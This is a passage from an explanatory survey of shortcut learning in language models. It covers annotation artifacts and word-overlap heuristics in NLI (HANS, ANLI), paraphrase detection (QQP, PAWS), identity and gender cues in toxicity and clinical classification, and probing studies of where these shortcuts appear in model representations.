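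Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on annotation artifacts. The gap supports this, but it probably overstates the effect, because the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as a doubtful label. The models clearly used the premise too, since DIIN got nearly three quarters of the hard pairs right, and a model that used only the cues fastText had found would get almost all of them wrong.

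The gap also shrank as models improved. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that a RoBERTa model reached 84.5% accuracy on the hard SNLI pairs and 92.7% on all SNLI pairs.

Gururangan and colleagues warn against training only on hard pairs. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. Models can also learn useful facts from some easy pairs, such as that a dog is an animal.

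### Three heuristics about shared words

The second kind of cue can be detected only by comparing the premise with the hypothesis. A quick way to write an entailment is to drop words from the premise and perhaps reorder the rest. Gururangan and colleagues found that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in 8.8% of SNLI entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs. With three equally common labels, about 96% of such pairs are therefore entailments (8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)).

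McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests for three heuristics based on such matches, each of which predicts entailment too often.

| Heuristic | Predicts entailment if the hypothesis ... | Premise | Hypothesis that it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
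| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap, so the lexical overlap heuristic covers the other two. All three work well on MNLI. As with lexical overlap, far more training pairs support the subsequence heuristic (1,274) than contradict it (72), and the same is true of the constituent heuristic (1,004 against 58).

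A model may learn little even from these exceptions. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could handle those 133 pairs by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in only one of the two sentences means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues generated the test pairs from templates. One template has the premise "The [noun] by the [noun] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]", which gives pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic gives the right answer on five of its templates and the wrong answer on the other five. With 1,000 examples per template, there are 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

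McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. Otherwise, given "The student read the book", a model could reject the hypothesis "The book read the student" simply because it is absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the constructions they needed, so that a model would not fail because a construction was new to it. HANS counts an answer of either neutral or contradiction as "not entailed".

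### How BERT scored in 2019

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it reached 84% accuracy. They also tested it on HANS, where guessing would give 50%.

| Heuristic | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

A model that always answered "entailment" would get 100% on the entailed pairs, so high scores there are not evidence of skill. The average over all six cells is 55%. Three older models did even worse on most of the non-entailed pairs, scoring between 1% and 11%.

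BERT did not always apply the heuristics. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". But it failed on every pair that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". For premises with "if" or "unless", it correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses that restated the conditional clause, but none that restated the main clause.

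Odd sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" may be hard for people too, but people and BERT made different kinds of mistakes. After McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of the online participants for failing simple control questions, the rest scored 76% on a sample of the sentences, compared with the 92% that an earlier study had found for people on MNLI. Three linguists scored 97%. The online participants were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were on non-entailed pairs.

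BERT also seems to have had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Earlier work had found that it does well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. To test whether the training data was the problem, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same (84.4%, up from 84.1%).

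Since the new pairs came from the same templates as the test, BERT might only have memorised the templates. A further experiment left some templates out of training and tested BERT on them. For pairs like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", accuracy rose from 1% to 93% although BERT had seen no examples of this type.

The additional data reduced one shortcut but apparently taught BERT another, which was to treat the passive itself as a cue. When the passives in that data all entailed their hypotheses, or all did not, BERT misclassified every passive example with the opposite label. On a separate dataset of comparisons ("X is not more nasty than Y"), the additional data raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

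### Attempts at cleaner data

A model can learn about the constructions in generated templates, but the templates cannot cover the variety of ordinary language. Researchers on several projects have instead changed the task they give crowd workers.

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) asked writers to fool a model. Each writer received a short passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis that fit the label, and immediately saw the probabilities that the model gave to the three labels. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to 5 times per passage in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. For example, one passage mentioned a journalist's assassination, and the hypothesis was that another individual had "laid waste to" him. The correct label was entailment, but the model predicted neutral, and the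 writer guessed that it had not learned the phrase.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new examples and used it in the next round. Writers tried to fool a large BERT model in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. They caused confirmed errors in 18% of their attempts in the first round and in 8 to 9% in the later ones. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the 162,865 training examples also include attempts that the model got right.

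Cues in the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI are of little use on ANLI. A RoBERTa model trained only on those hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 62% on MNLI, but between 29% and 33% on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. This is partly because the people who wrote ANLI's hypotheses were trying to fool models trained on SNLI and MNLI. When Nie and colleagues trained the hypothesis-only model on ANLI, it scored 51%, 43% and 42% on the three rounds, so ANLI has its own cues, though weaker ones.

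It is less clear that training on ANLI removes models' shortcuts. Nie and colleagues ran a set of "stress tests", one of which adds "and true is true" to a hypothesis to lower the word overlap without changing the label. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%. They report that ANLI also helped with word overlap and negation, but RoBERTa's accuracy on these two tests hardly changed (on the familiar genres, it went from 67.9% to 67.4% for word overlap and from 61.9% to 62.2% for negation).

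Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked workers to edit 2,500 pairs sampled from SNLI instead of writing new ones. Some workers changed the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels in turn, and others did the same with the premise, always making as few changes as possible. For instance, one premise describes a girl who has a tennis ball "in her left pocket", which entails the hypothesis that a girl has a tennis ball in her pocket. A worker deleted the quoted words, and the label became neutral. Three other workers checked each pair, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data.

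Each original hypothesis now occurs with three premises and three different labels, so it no longer gives away the answer. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 original and revised pairs reached 44% on ordinary SNLI data, compared with 60% for one trained on 8,300 original pairs. (With 500,000 original pairs the figure was 69%, but part of that difference is due to the amount of data.)

Training on the mixed data also helped full models. BERT trained this way scored 65% on pairs with a revised premise, compared with 45% when trained on the same number of original pairs, but it scored about four points lower on ordinary SNLI.

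Editing the hypothesis is a weaker remedy than editing the premise. "No" was among the words workers most often inserted when turning an entailment into a contradiction, so the habit of marking contradictions with negation persisted despite the new instructions. The hypothesis-only model trained on 500,000 original pairs still scored 53% on the revised hypotheses. On pairs with revised premises, it scored 15%, far below chance, because the old cues now predicted the wrong label.

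*WANLI* (2022) used a language model, GPT-3, to generate examples, which human workers then revised and evaluated. The reasoning is that people are better at judging and improving sentences than at inventing thousands of varied ones.

Newer datasets often include checks for known cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, tried a rule based only on the share of words the two sentences have in common. The rule predicts "entailment" for the highest overlap, "contradiction" for the middle range and "neutral" for the lowest. Its F1 score was 57% on the unfiltered English data, 54% on the normal version of the final dataset and 40% on the hard version, so filtering weakened the cue considerably only in the hard version.

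### Results from 2025 and 2026

Small models fine-tuned on MNLI still fail on HANS much as they did in 2019. The BERT model that Ravuru and Srivastava trained in the standard way scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. It averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap, with large differences between training runs.

They then tried *product-of-experts* training, a common remedy. A second, deliberately biased model predicts the label from the cues alone, and training multiplies its probabilities by those of the main model, so the main model gains little from learning what the cues already predict. Accuracy on the same non-entailed pairs rose to 40% with single-word cues. It rose to 54% with the more complex cues their own system had found, such as differences in length or a combination of words in both sentences, but results again varied widely between runs. Accuracy on HANS as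 a whole reached only 64%, and MNLI accuracy fell by about one point.

The same kind of training has a smaller effect on hypothesis-only cues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this training lowered a measure of agreement with a biased, hypothesis-only model on SNLI from 49.9% to 45.0%. The words that made the biased model most confident of a contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", similar to the 2018 results.

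Giving a model an explicit analysis of each sentence's meaning does not solve the problem either. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) added graphs that represent who does what to whom, but this mostly replaced a bias toward "entailment" with the opposite bias. Fine-tuned models given only text answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, while those given both text and graphs answered "not entailed" for about 87%. Half the pairs are entailments, so accuracy cannot have been more than about 55% without the graphs and 63% with them.

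Large language models that answer from a prompt have made clear progress on adversarial examples. In 2019, a large BERT model trained on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset scored 86% on MNLI but 49% on ANLI. In tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, GPT-4o scored lower on MNLI (81.5%) but much higher on ANLI (71.4%). Grok 4.7 reached 77.9% on ANLI, on a smaller sample. A lower MNLI score is not necessarily a weakness, since fine-tuning on MNLI also teaches a model the habits of the people who wrote the dataset's examples. But ANLI has been public since 2019, so some of its examples may have been in the newer models' training data.

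These models can still answer many pairs correctly without information that should matter. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every verb from the test pairs, the four commercial and open systems they compared kept 47% to 68% of their above-chance accuracy on ANLI and 50% to 71% on MNLI. Some pairs can be solved without verbs, for example when the answer depends on a date, so not all of this accuracy comes from shortcuts.

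Shared words seem to help large models as well. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on inferences that involve metaphors and found that accuracy tended to be lower on datasets where premise and hypothesis shared fewer words. Those datasets also tended to have longer sentences, so the two effects are hard to separate. HANS isolates the overlap heuristic by using pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning. Neither this comparison nor ANLI does that, so the progress on ANLI does not show that large models have stopped using the heuristic.

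## Shortcuts in paraphrase detection and other text classification

Word overlap is also a strong cue in paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences or questions have the same meaning. A widely used dataset for this task is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which the question-and-answer website Quora released in 2017. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) reports that the dataset has 404,290 labelled pairs, of which 37% are duplicates, or questions with the same meaning.

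### How Quora's sampling created cues

Quora's first sample had far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions", which are about the same topic but ask different things. Few non-duplicates in QQP have high word overlap. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found about 1,000 pairs whose questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of these were duplicates. The odds of being a duplicate are 4 for these pairs and 0.59 for the dataset as a whole, a ratio of about 7.

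The sampling also left a cue that doesn't depend on the questions' text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, trained a classifier only on how often each of the two questions occurs in the dataset and how many other questions are paired with both. It was right 79.6% of the time on a test set in which half the pairs were duplicates. A classifier that used 15 simple features of the text, including word overlap, reached 68.2%, and a neural network given the questions' full text reached 82.6%. A pair is usually a duplicate if both questions occur often, and usually not if only one does. The researchers suspect that the related questions Quora added occur in few other pairs.

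A text classifier doesn't receive these counts, but it could learn what frequent questions tend to look like. To test this, Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a neural network on QQP and paired each training question with itself. All of these pairs are duplicates, but the network gave lower scores to pairs made from questions that occur only once in the data.

To fix this, they weight the examples so that the counts no longer predict the label. Suppose 80% of the pairs with certain counts are duplicates and the aim is an even split. Each duplicate then gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each non-duplicate 1/0.2 = 5. Among 100 such pairs, the 80 duplicates have a total weight of 100, and so do the 20 non-duplicates. Weighting is harder for word overlap because QQP has so few pairs with the same words but different meanings.

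The labels are also noisy. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* (2023) cites a check of 200 pairs in which an independent reviewer agreed with Quora's label 83.5% of the time. BERT models reach about 91% on QQP, so they may have learned some of Quora's labelling habits as well as what the questions mean.

### PAWS: the same words in a different order

Zhang, Baldridge and He built PAWS ("Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling"), a dataset of the pairs that QQP lacks. In their example, "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC" but not the same as "Flights from Florida to New York", which uses the same words as the first.

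They produced most of the non-paraphrases by swapping words. Software first labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. It then uses the sequence of labels as a template and fills it from left to right with words from the same sentence, using each word once. A place name can therefore only replace another place name. A language model scores the partial sentences, and only the 100 best continue to the next step. The method then takes the best sentence that differs from the original and keeps it if the language model assigns it a probability close to or above that of the original. For example, the method turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?"

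People then corrected or rejected the generated sentences, and five annotators judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang, Baldridge and He used only pairs on which at least four annotators agreed. Non-paraphrases made up 67% of the swapped pairs from Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia.

To get more paraphrases from the Wikipedia sentences, they used back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into German and back into English. This usually preserves the meaning but can change the word order. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". They kept translations that shared nearly all their words with the original, and annotators judged 95% of these pairs to be paraphrases.

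A model trained only on the swapped pairs and the back-translated pairs could have learned to answer "paraphrase" whenever a sentence looked machine-translated. The dataset therefore also pairs the swapped version of a sentence with the back-translation of the original. If the swap changed the meaning and the translation did not, the new pair is a non-paraphrase, so translated sentences occur with both labels.

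PAWS has 108,463 pairs. The part based on Quora questions contains 11,988 for training and 677 for testing. The table shows accuracy in percent for four models trained with and without the PAWS examples.

| Model | Trained on QQP, tested on QQP | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS | Trained on both, tested on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (almost no word order) | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM (reads each question separately) | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
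| DIIN (compares the questions word by word) | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Only 28% of the 677 test pairs are duplicates, so a model would get 28% accuracy by always answering "duplicate" and 72% by always answering "not duplicate". The models trained only on QQP scored close to 28%, as expected if they relied on word overlap. Adding the PAWS examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy by 51.5 points, but only to 13 points above the 72% baseline. The area under the precision-recall curve gives clearer evidence of learning, because it does not depend on the threshold the model uses to separate the labels. It would be about 28% for random scores, and BERT's rose from 35% to 83%.

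BERT's accuracy on QQP was 90.5% with or without the additional data, so QQP accuracy could not show which model had learned to use word order.

The models could have learned quirks of PAWS instead of the importance of word order. To check this, Zhang, Baldridge and He tested DIIN on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, using the same area measure. DIIN scored 46%, about chance, when trained on QQP alone, and 71% when also trained on the Quora part of PAWS. Training on the Wikipedia part raised the score to 93%. Much, but not all, of what DIIN learned therefore carried over to a different kind of text.

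Debiasing methods that do not train on PAWS examples have recovered less accuracy. In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained one small, deliberately biased model per label and used product-of-experts training to steer BERT away from what these models had learned. BERT's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 58.1% on PAWS but fell from 91.0% to 86.8% on QQP. Some of the gain may come from BERT predicting "duplicate" less often.

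### Larger models and longer training

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) studied the overlap cue in models trained on MNLI, QQP and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They tested the MNLI models on the lexical overlap part of HANS and the QQP models on the Quora part of PAWS.

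ALSQA is a reading comprehension test set of 365 questions that crowd workers rewrote to use more words from the passage. In one example, the passage says that a region borders Arizona to the east and Mexico to the south, and the question is "What is at the south border with Arizona?" Most of the question's words occur in the passage, but the passage doesn't answer it. A model that relied on word overlap would treat it as answerable.

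Bandel and colleagues measured a model's reliance on overlap as its accuracy where the shortcut gives the right answer minus its accuracy where the shortcut gives the wrong one. They trained each model six times and took the median. The table shows both accuracies in percent, with the examples that fit the shortcut first. ELECTRA is another pretrained model related to BERT.

| Task | Model | After 1 epoch | After 6 epochs |
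|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | BERT-base | 97.3 / 3.6 | 62.0 / 43.5 |
| NLI | RoBERTa-base | 99.4 / 9.7 | 98.0 / 76.8 |
| NLI | RoBERTa-large | 99.8 / 81.4 | 99.6 / 92.4 |
| Paraphrase detection | RoBERTa-base | 93.7 / 9.3 | 90.1 / 21.9 |
| Paraphrase detection | RoBERTa-large | 95.0 / 19.0 | 94.8 / 23.9 |
| Paraphrase detection | ELECTRA-base | 89.3 / 17.5 | 89.5 / 35.1 |
| Paraphrase detection | ELECTRA-large | 98.4 / 23.9 | 93.7 / 42.0 |
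| Reading comprehension | ELECTRA-base | 90.8 / 53.7 | 90.5 / 54.6 |
| Reading comprehension | ELECTRA-large | 89.5 / 71.4 | 91.1 / 72.3 |

In NLI, model size and training time both made a large difference. With longer training, RoBERTa-base's accuracy on the pairs that contradict the shortcut rose from 9.7% to 76.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data rose by only about one point. In reading comprehension, size mattered, but training beyond the first epoch made almost no difference. Bandel and colleagues found that ELECTRA-large relied on overlap more in the middle of the first epoch than later, so its reliance may have started to fall before the first measurement in the table.

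The gap between the two accuracies can be misleading. For BERT-base on NLI, the gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but average accuracy across the two equally large groups only rose from about 50% to 53%. The model had largely stopped following the shortcut without learning to classify the pairs correctly. The gap can also make a better model look worse. After six epochs on QQP, RoBERTa-large had a larger gap than RoBERTa-base (70.9 against 68.2 points), even though it was more accurate on both groups.

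Paraphrase detection remained the hardest task. The best model, ELECTRA-large, got 56.6% of the PAWS pairs right, less than it would have scored by always answering "not duplicate".

Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from rare examples because of their pretraining. They compared how well models predicted the words in sentences from new Wikipedia articles. RoBERTa-large had 33% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than RoBERTa-base on improbable sentences, but only 8% lower on probable ones. This result fits their explanation, but does not show that the same ability helps on PAWS.

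### Newer language models

Bandel and colleagues studied models with at most 355 million parameters. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. They fine-tuned the models on only 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, not on Quora pairs. OPT 30B, a model from 2022, reached 96.1% on SNLI but 49.7% on PAWS. The newer OLMo2 32B reached 69.6% on PAWS after training on SNLI and 66.9% after training on MNLI. Counterexamples to the overlap rule are so rare in MNLI that a sample of 128 pairs will usually contain none, so the models must have relied mostly on what they had learned in pretraining.

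*Beyond BLEU* (2026) uses PAWS-X, a version of PAWS in seven languages, to compare two measures of sentence similarity. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, while the other measure is based on question answering and uses the language model Qwen2.5-32B. In English, a true paraphrase scored higher than a pair with a changed meaning 87.5% of the time with the question-answering measure and 70.5% with BLEU, where chance would be 50%. The averages over all seven languages were 83% and 61%. A language model can thus detect many changes in meaning that word matching misses, but this setup still ranks a fair number of pairs wrongly.

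Many applications compare a vector for each text instead of asking a model whether two texts mean the same thing. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested such vectors on groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but differs in meaning. A model succeeds if the vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's. Two recent models trained specifically to produce such vectors were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did much worse when it changed only a property, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who acts on whom.

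The flights example involves the second kind of change. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that participants' roles in an event only weakly influenced the sentence vectors of four language models. However, some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, captured these roles reliably. A model may therefore have the information it needs to tell two sentences apart even when their vectors are very similar.

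### Identity groups in CivilComments

The topic of a text can also be a cue. CivilComments is a dataset of public comments from news websites. Crowd workers labelled how toxic each comment was and, for many comments, which identity groups it mentioned. Comments that mention certain groups, such as Muslims or gay people, are toxic more often than other comments, mainly because people write abusive comments about these groups and not because of an annotation artifact. The link is still spurious, because mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic.

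Most comments that mention a group are harmless, so the mention is a poor test for toxicity by itself, but it can cause errors when a classifier combines it with other cues. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 30% of the comments that mention a group are toxic, compared with 10% of the rest. The odds ratio is then (30/70) / (10/90), or about 3.9. Suppose also that a comment's other words suggest a 30% chance of toxicity, which is odds of 0.43. If a classifier treats the mention as independent evidence, it multiplies these odds by 3.9 and gets 1.65, or a 62% chance. With a 50% threshold, adding the mention would therefore cause the classifier to flag a comment it would otherwise accept.

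Such errors fall mostly on harmless comments about the groups concerned, including those that members write about themselves.

### Gender and substance use in clinical notes

Shortcuts can also appear in models not fine-tuned for the task. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed that a patient had a given disease. They asked about 16 diseases and asked each question twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender in the prompt. The medical evidence was the same both times, so the answer should have been too.

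The answer changed in 25% of cases overall, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension, with diabetes at 35.1%. With a reworded prompt, the overall rate was 21%. The researchers did not edit the summaries, many of which probably contain "he" or "she". In those cases, one of the two prompts would have contradicted the summary, which may have caused some of the changes.

The second cue was the mention of alcohol or smoking in notes about patients' social history. Llama had to decide whether a note documented drug use, which drinking or smoking does not establish. When Sakib and colleagues removed these mentions, Llama's answer changed for 31.7% of the notes. They also cite an earlier study of GPT-4. In 37% of cases in that study, changing only a patient's gender or race affected whether the model ranked the correct diagnosis first.

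Their correction method can be used without knowing the cue. It measures whether the model favours "yes" or "no" at each layer, and how strongly. If an early layer and the final layer favour the same answer and the preference is clearly stronger in the final layer, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If both favour "yes" but the preference is hardly stronger in the final layer, it pushes the output towards "no". It leaves all other outputs unchanged.

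For Llama, this fixed 17.7% of the errors on the 16 diseases and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on the gender word, but only 4.9% of those that occurred with both genders. The share of answers that changed with gender fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%, and for two diseases it rose. The method worked better for alcohol and smoking, where the share fell from 31.7% to 16.8%. On the disease questions, it also fixed 8.5% of Mistral 7B's errors and 22.3% of Qwen3 8B's, though these figures alone do not show how much either model relied on gender.

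## How a learned shortcut shows inside the model

A challenge set can show that a model uses a shortcut, but not where in the model the shortcut arises or whether the information needed for a correct answer is still present. To find out, researchers examine the hidden representations, most often by *probing*. A probe is a small, usually linear classifier trained to predict some property of an input from its hidden representation while the model stays frozen. For example, one could collect the [CLS] vectors of 1,000 hypotheses, half of them with "not", train a probe on 800 of them to predict whether "not" is present, and test it on the other 200. Accuracy well above 50% would mean that the vectors contain information about negation.

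### Where the HANS heuristics appear in BERT

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) looked for the three HANS heuristics in the 24 layers of BERT-large. They fine-tuned the model on up to 16,000 non-neutral MNLI pairs, then probed the [CLS] vectors it produced for MNLI and HANS pairs.

Each pair went through the model twice as a question beginning "Does it follow that", once answered "yes" and once "no". The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on the correct labels. The unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels and searches for a direction in the vectors that gives the "yes" and "no" versions of a pair opposite truth values, since only one of them can be true. CCS therefore depends on a distinction already present in the vectors, whereas a supervised probe may learn part of the task from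 its labels.

The table shows accuracy in percent at layer 23, where chance is 50%.

| Fine-tuning data | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | CCS, MNLI | CCS, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 61 | just over 50 | just over 50 |
| 100 MNLI pairs | 58 | 68 | 53 | 51 |
| 1,000 MNLI pairs | 71 | 70 | 69 | 53 |
| 8,000 MNLI pairs | 73 | 58 | 70 | 51 |
| 16,000 MNLI pairs | 86 | 72 | 65 | 51 |
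| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs | 83 | 83 | 84 | 65 |

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux measure reliance on the heuristics by how much higher the supervised probe scores on MNLI than on HANS. Before fine-tuning, it scored no higher on MNLI. BERT's scores at that stage are too low to be strong evidence, but DeBERTa, a later relative, showed the same pattern with higher scores (68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS). The heuristics therefore seem to come from fine-tuning. The difference was 1 point after 1,000 training examples and about 15 points after 8,000, and it disappeared when the training data included HANS pairs.

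This measure is indirect. Fine-tuning on MNLI might make the vectors more informative about ordinary sentences than about the artificial ones in HANS. That difference would not explain why the HANS score fell from 70% to 58% between 1,000 and 8,000 examples. However, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux could not fully explain the fall either, and the fall was smaller at layer 24.

In the model trained on 16,000 pairs, the supervised probe stayed near or below 60% on both datasets up to layer 19. The two scores then separated:

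| Layer | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 61 | 77 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 85 |
| HANS | 57 | 53 | 57 | 69 | 72 | 67 |

The difference peaked at 27 points at layer 21, then narrowed because the HANS score rose again. The model's own answers on HANS stayed near chance, so its last layers contained information that it did not use. Only the probe with access to HANS labels extracted this information, as CCS stayed at 51%. CCS was also unstable, with five runs on MNLI with this model ranging from 52% to 88%, so the average of 65% is not a reliable summary.

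### Correct classes behind wrong answers

Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a much larger difference between a model's predictions and the information in its vectors. They fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI, then trained a new linear classifier on its last [CLS] vectors for each test set. Like the model's own *classifier head*, which is its final layer, the new classifier turns a [CLS] vector into a label, but it learns from the test set's labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

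| Test data | Model's own answers | New linear classifier | Same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| MNLI with irrelevant negation added | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |

The shuffled labels are a control. Scores on them exceed chance (50% on HANS, about 33% on the other test sets) because a classifier with 768 inputs can partly fit individual examples. The new classifier scored far above the control on every test set.

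On HANS, the model was right about 97.7% of the entailed pairs and 32.4% of the non-entailed pairs. When Delbari and Pilehvar plotted the vectors in three dimensions, the MNLI pairs formed three regions, one per label. Most of the HANS pairs lay in the entailment region, but the entailed and non-entailed pairs were clearly separate within it. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder (the layers before the head) has learned the features needed for HANS, and that the head's decision boundary is in the wrong place.

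This may credit the encoder with too much. A classifier trained on HANS labels has to distinguish only 15 templates from 15 others, and it might do so by detecting passive verbs or words like "if". However, the two classes became easier to separate as the amount of MNLI training data grew, which suggests that the encoder learned something relevant from MNLI.

For paraphrase detection, however, a new linear classifier on a BERT model fine-tuned on QQP reached only 61.4% on PAWS, compared with 57.2% with shuffled labels. The encoder may have learned less about paraphrases, or HANS may be easier to separate because its sentences come from templates and vary less than those in PAWS.

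Delbari and Pilehvar also question whether word overlap causes the errors on HANS. They trained BERT on 235,000 MNLI pairs, chosen so that all three labels were equally common at every level of overlap. Accuracy rose from 32.4% to 48.8% on non-entailed HANS pairs but fell from 97.7% to 79.1% on entailed pairs, and the overall score dropped slightly. They infer that overlap is not the main cause. A more cautious reading is that the correlation between overlap and entailment made the model predict entailment too often, and that removing it did not teach the model to use sentence structure.

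### Debiasing can make a cue easier to find

A probe can also test for the cue itself. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained probes to detect full lexical overlap and subsequences, the cues behind two of the HANS heuristics. They compared a standard fine-tuned BERT with eight versions debiased by product-of-experts training or similar methods.

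Their measure, *compression*, reflects how easily a probe can extract the property. Recording 1,000 equally likely yes-or-no answers takes 1,000 bits. A probe that predicts the answers well from the vectors reduces that number, and if 250 bits are enough, the compression is 4. The calculation trains the probe on a growing share of the data and adds up its errors on each new portion, so a probe that needs few examples scores higher. The results below are for MNLI, with accuracy in percent on the non-entailed HANS pairs for the same heuristic.

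| Version of BERT | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Eight debiased versions | 3.6–4.9 | 53.2–75.3 | 3.9–4.7 | 13.2–57.6 |

Fine-tuning made both cues easier to extract, and every debiasing method made them easier still, even though the debiased models relied on them less. Strengthening one method further raised compression, the measure of how easily a cue can be extracted. On SNLI, however, two of the methods improved accuracy on HANS but lowered compression. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, but each correlation is based on only six to eight models.

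One possible explanation is that to treat high-overlap pairs more cautiously, a model has to distinguish them from other pairs. Whatever the reason, a cue that is easy to find in a model's hidden representations may have little influence on its predictions.

### Why a probe is weak evidence of use

A probe may detect a correlated property instead of the one it was meant to detect. If 80% of the hypotheses with negation are contradictions and 80% of those without it are not, a probe for negation can reach 80% accuracy from information about the label alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use such correlated information even when doing so does not improve its accuracy.

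Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. In an invented example, each vector has two values, one for negation and one for contradiction. Two examples with negation lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it lie at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first value separates the two classes perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both values equally also separates them perfectly, but with a larger margin of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Maximising the margin therefore means choosing the probe that mixes negation with contradiction over the one that uses negation alone.

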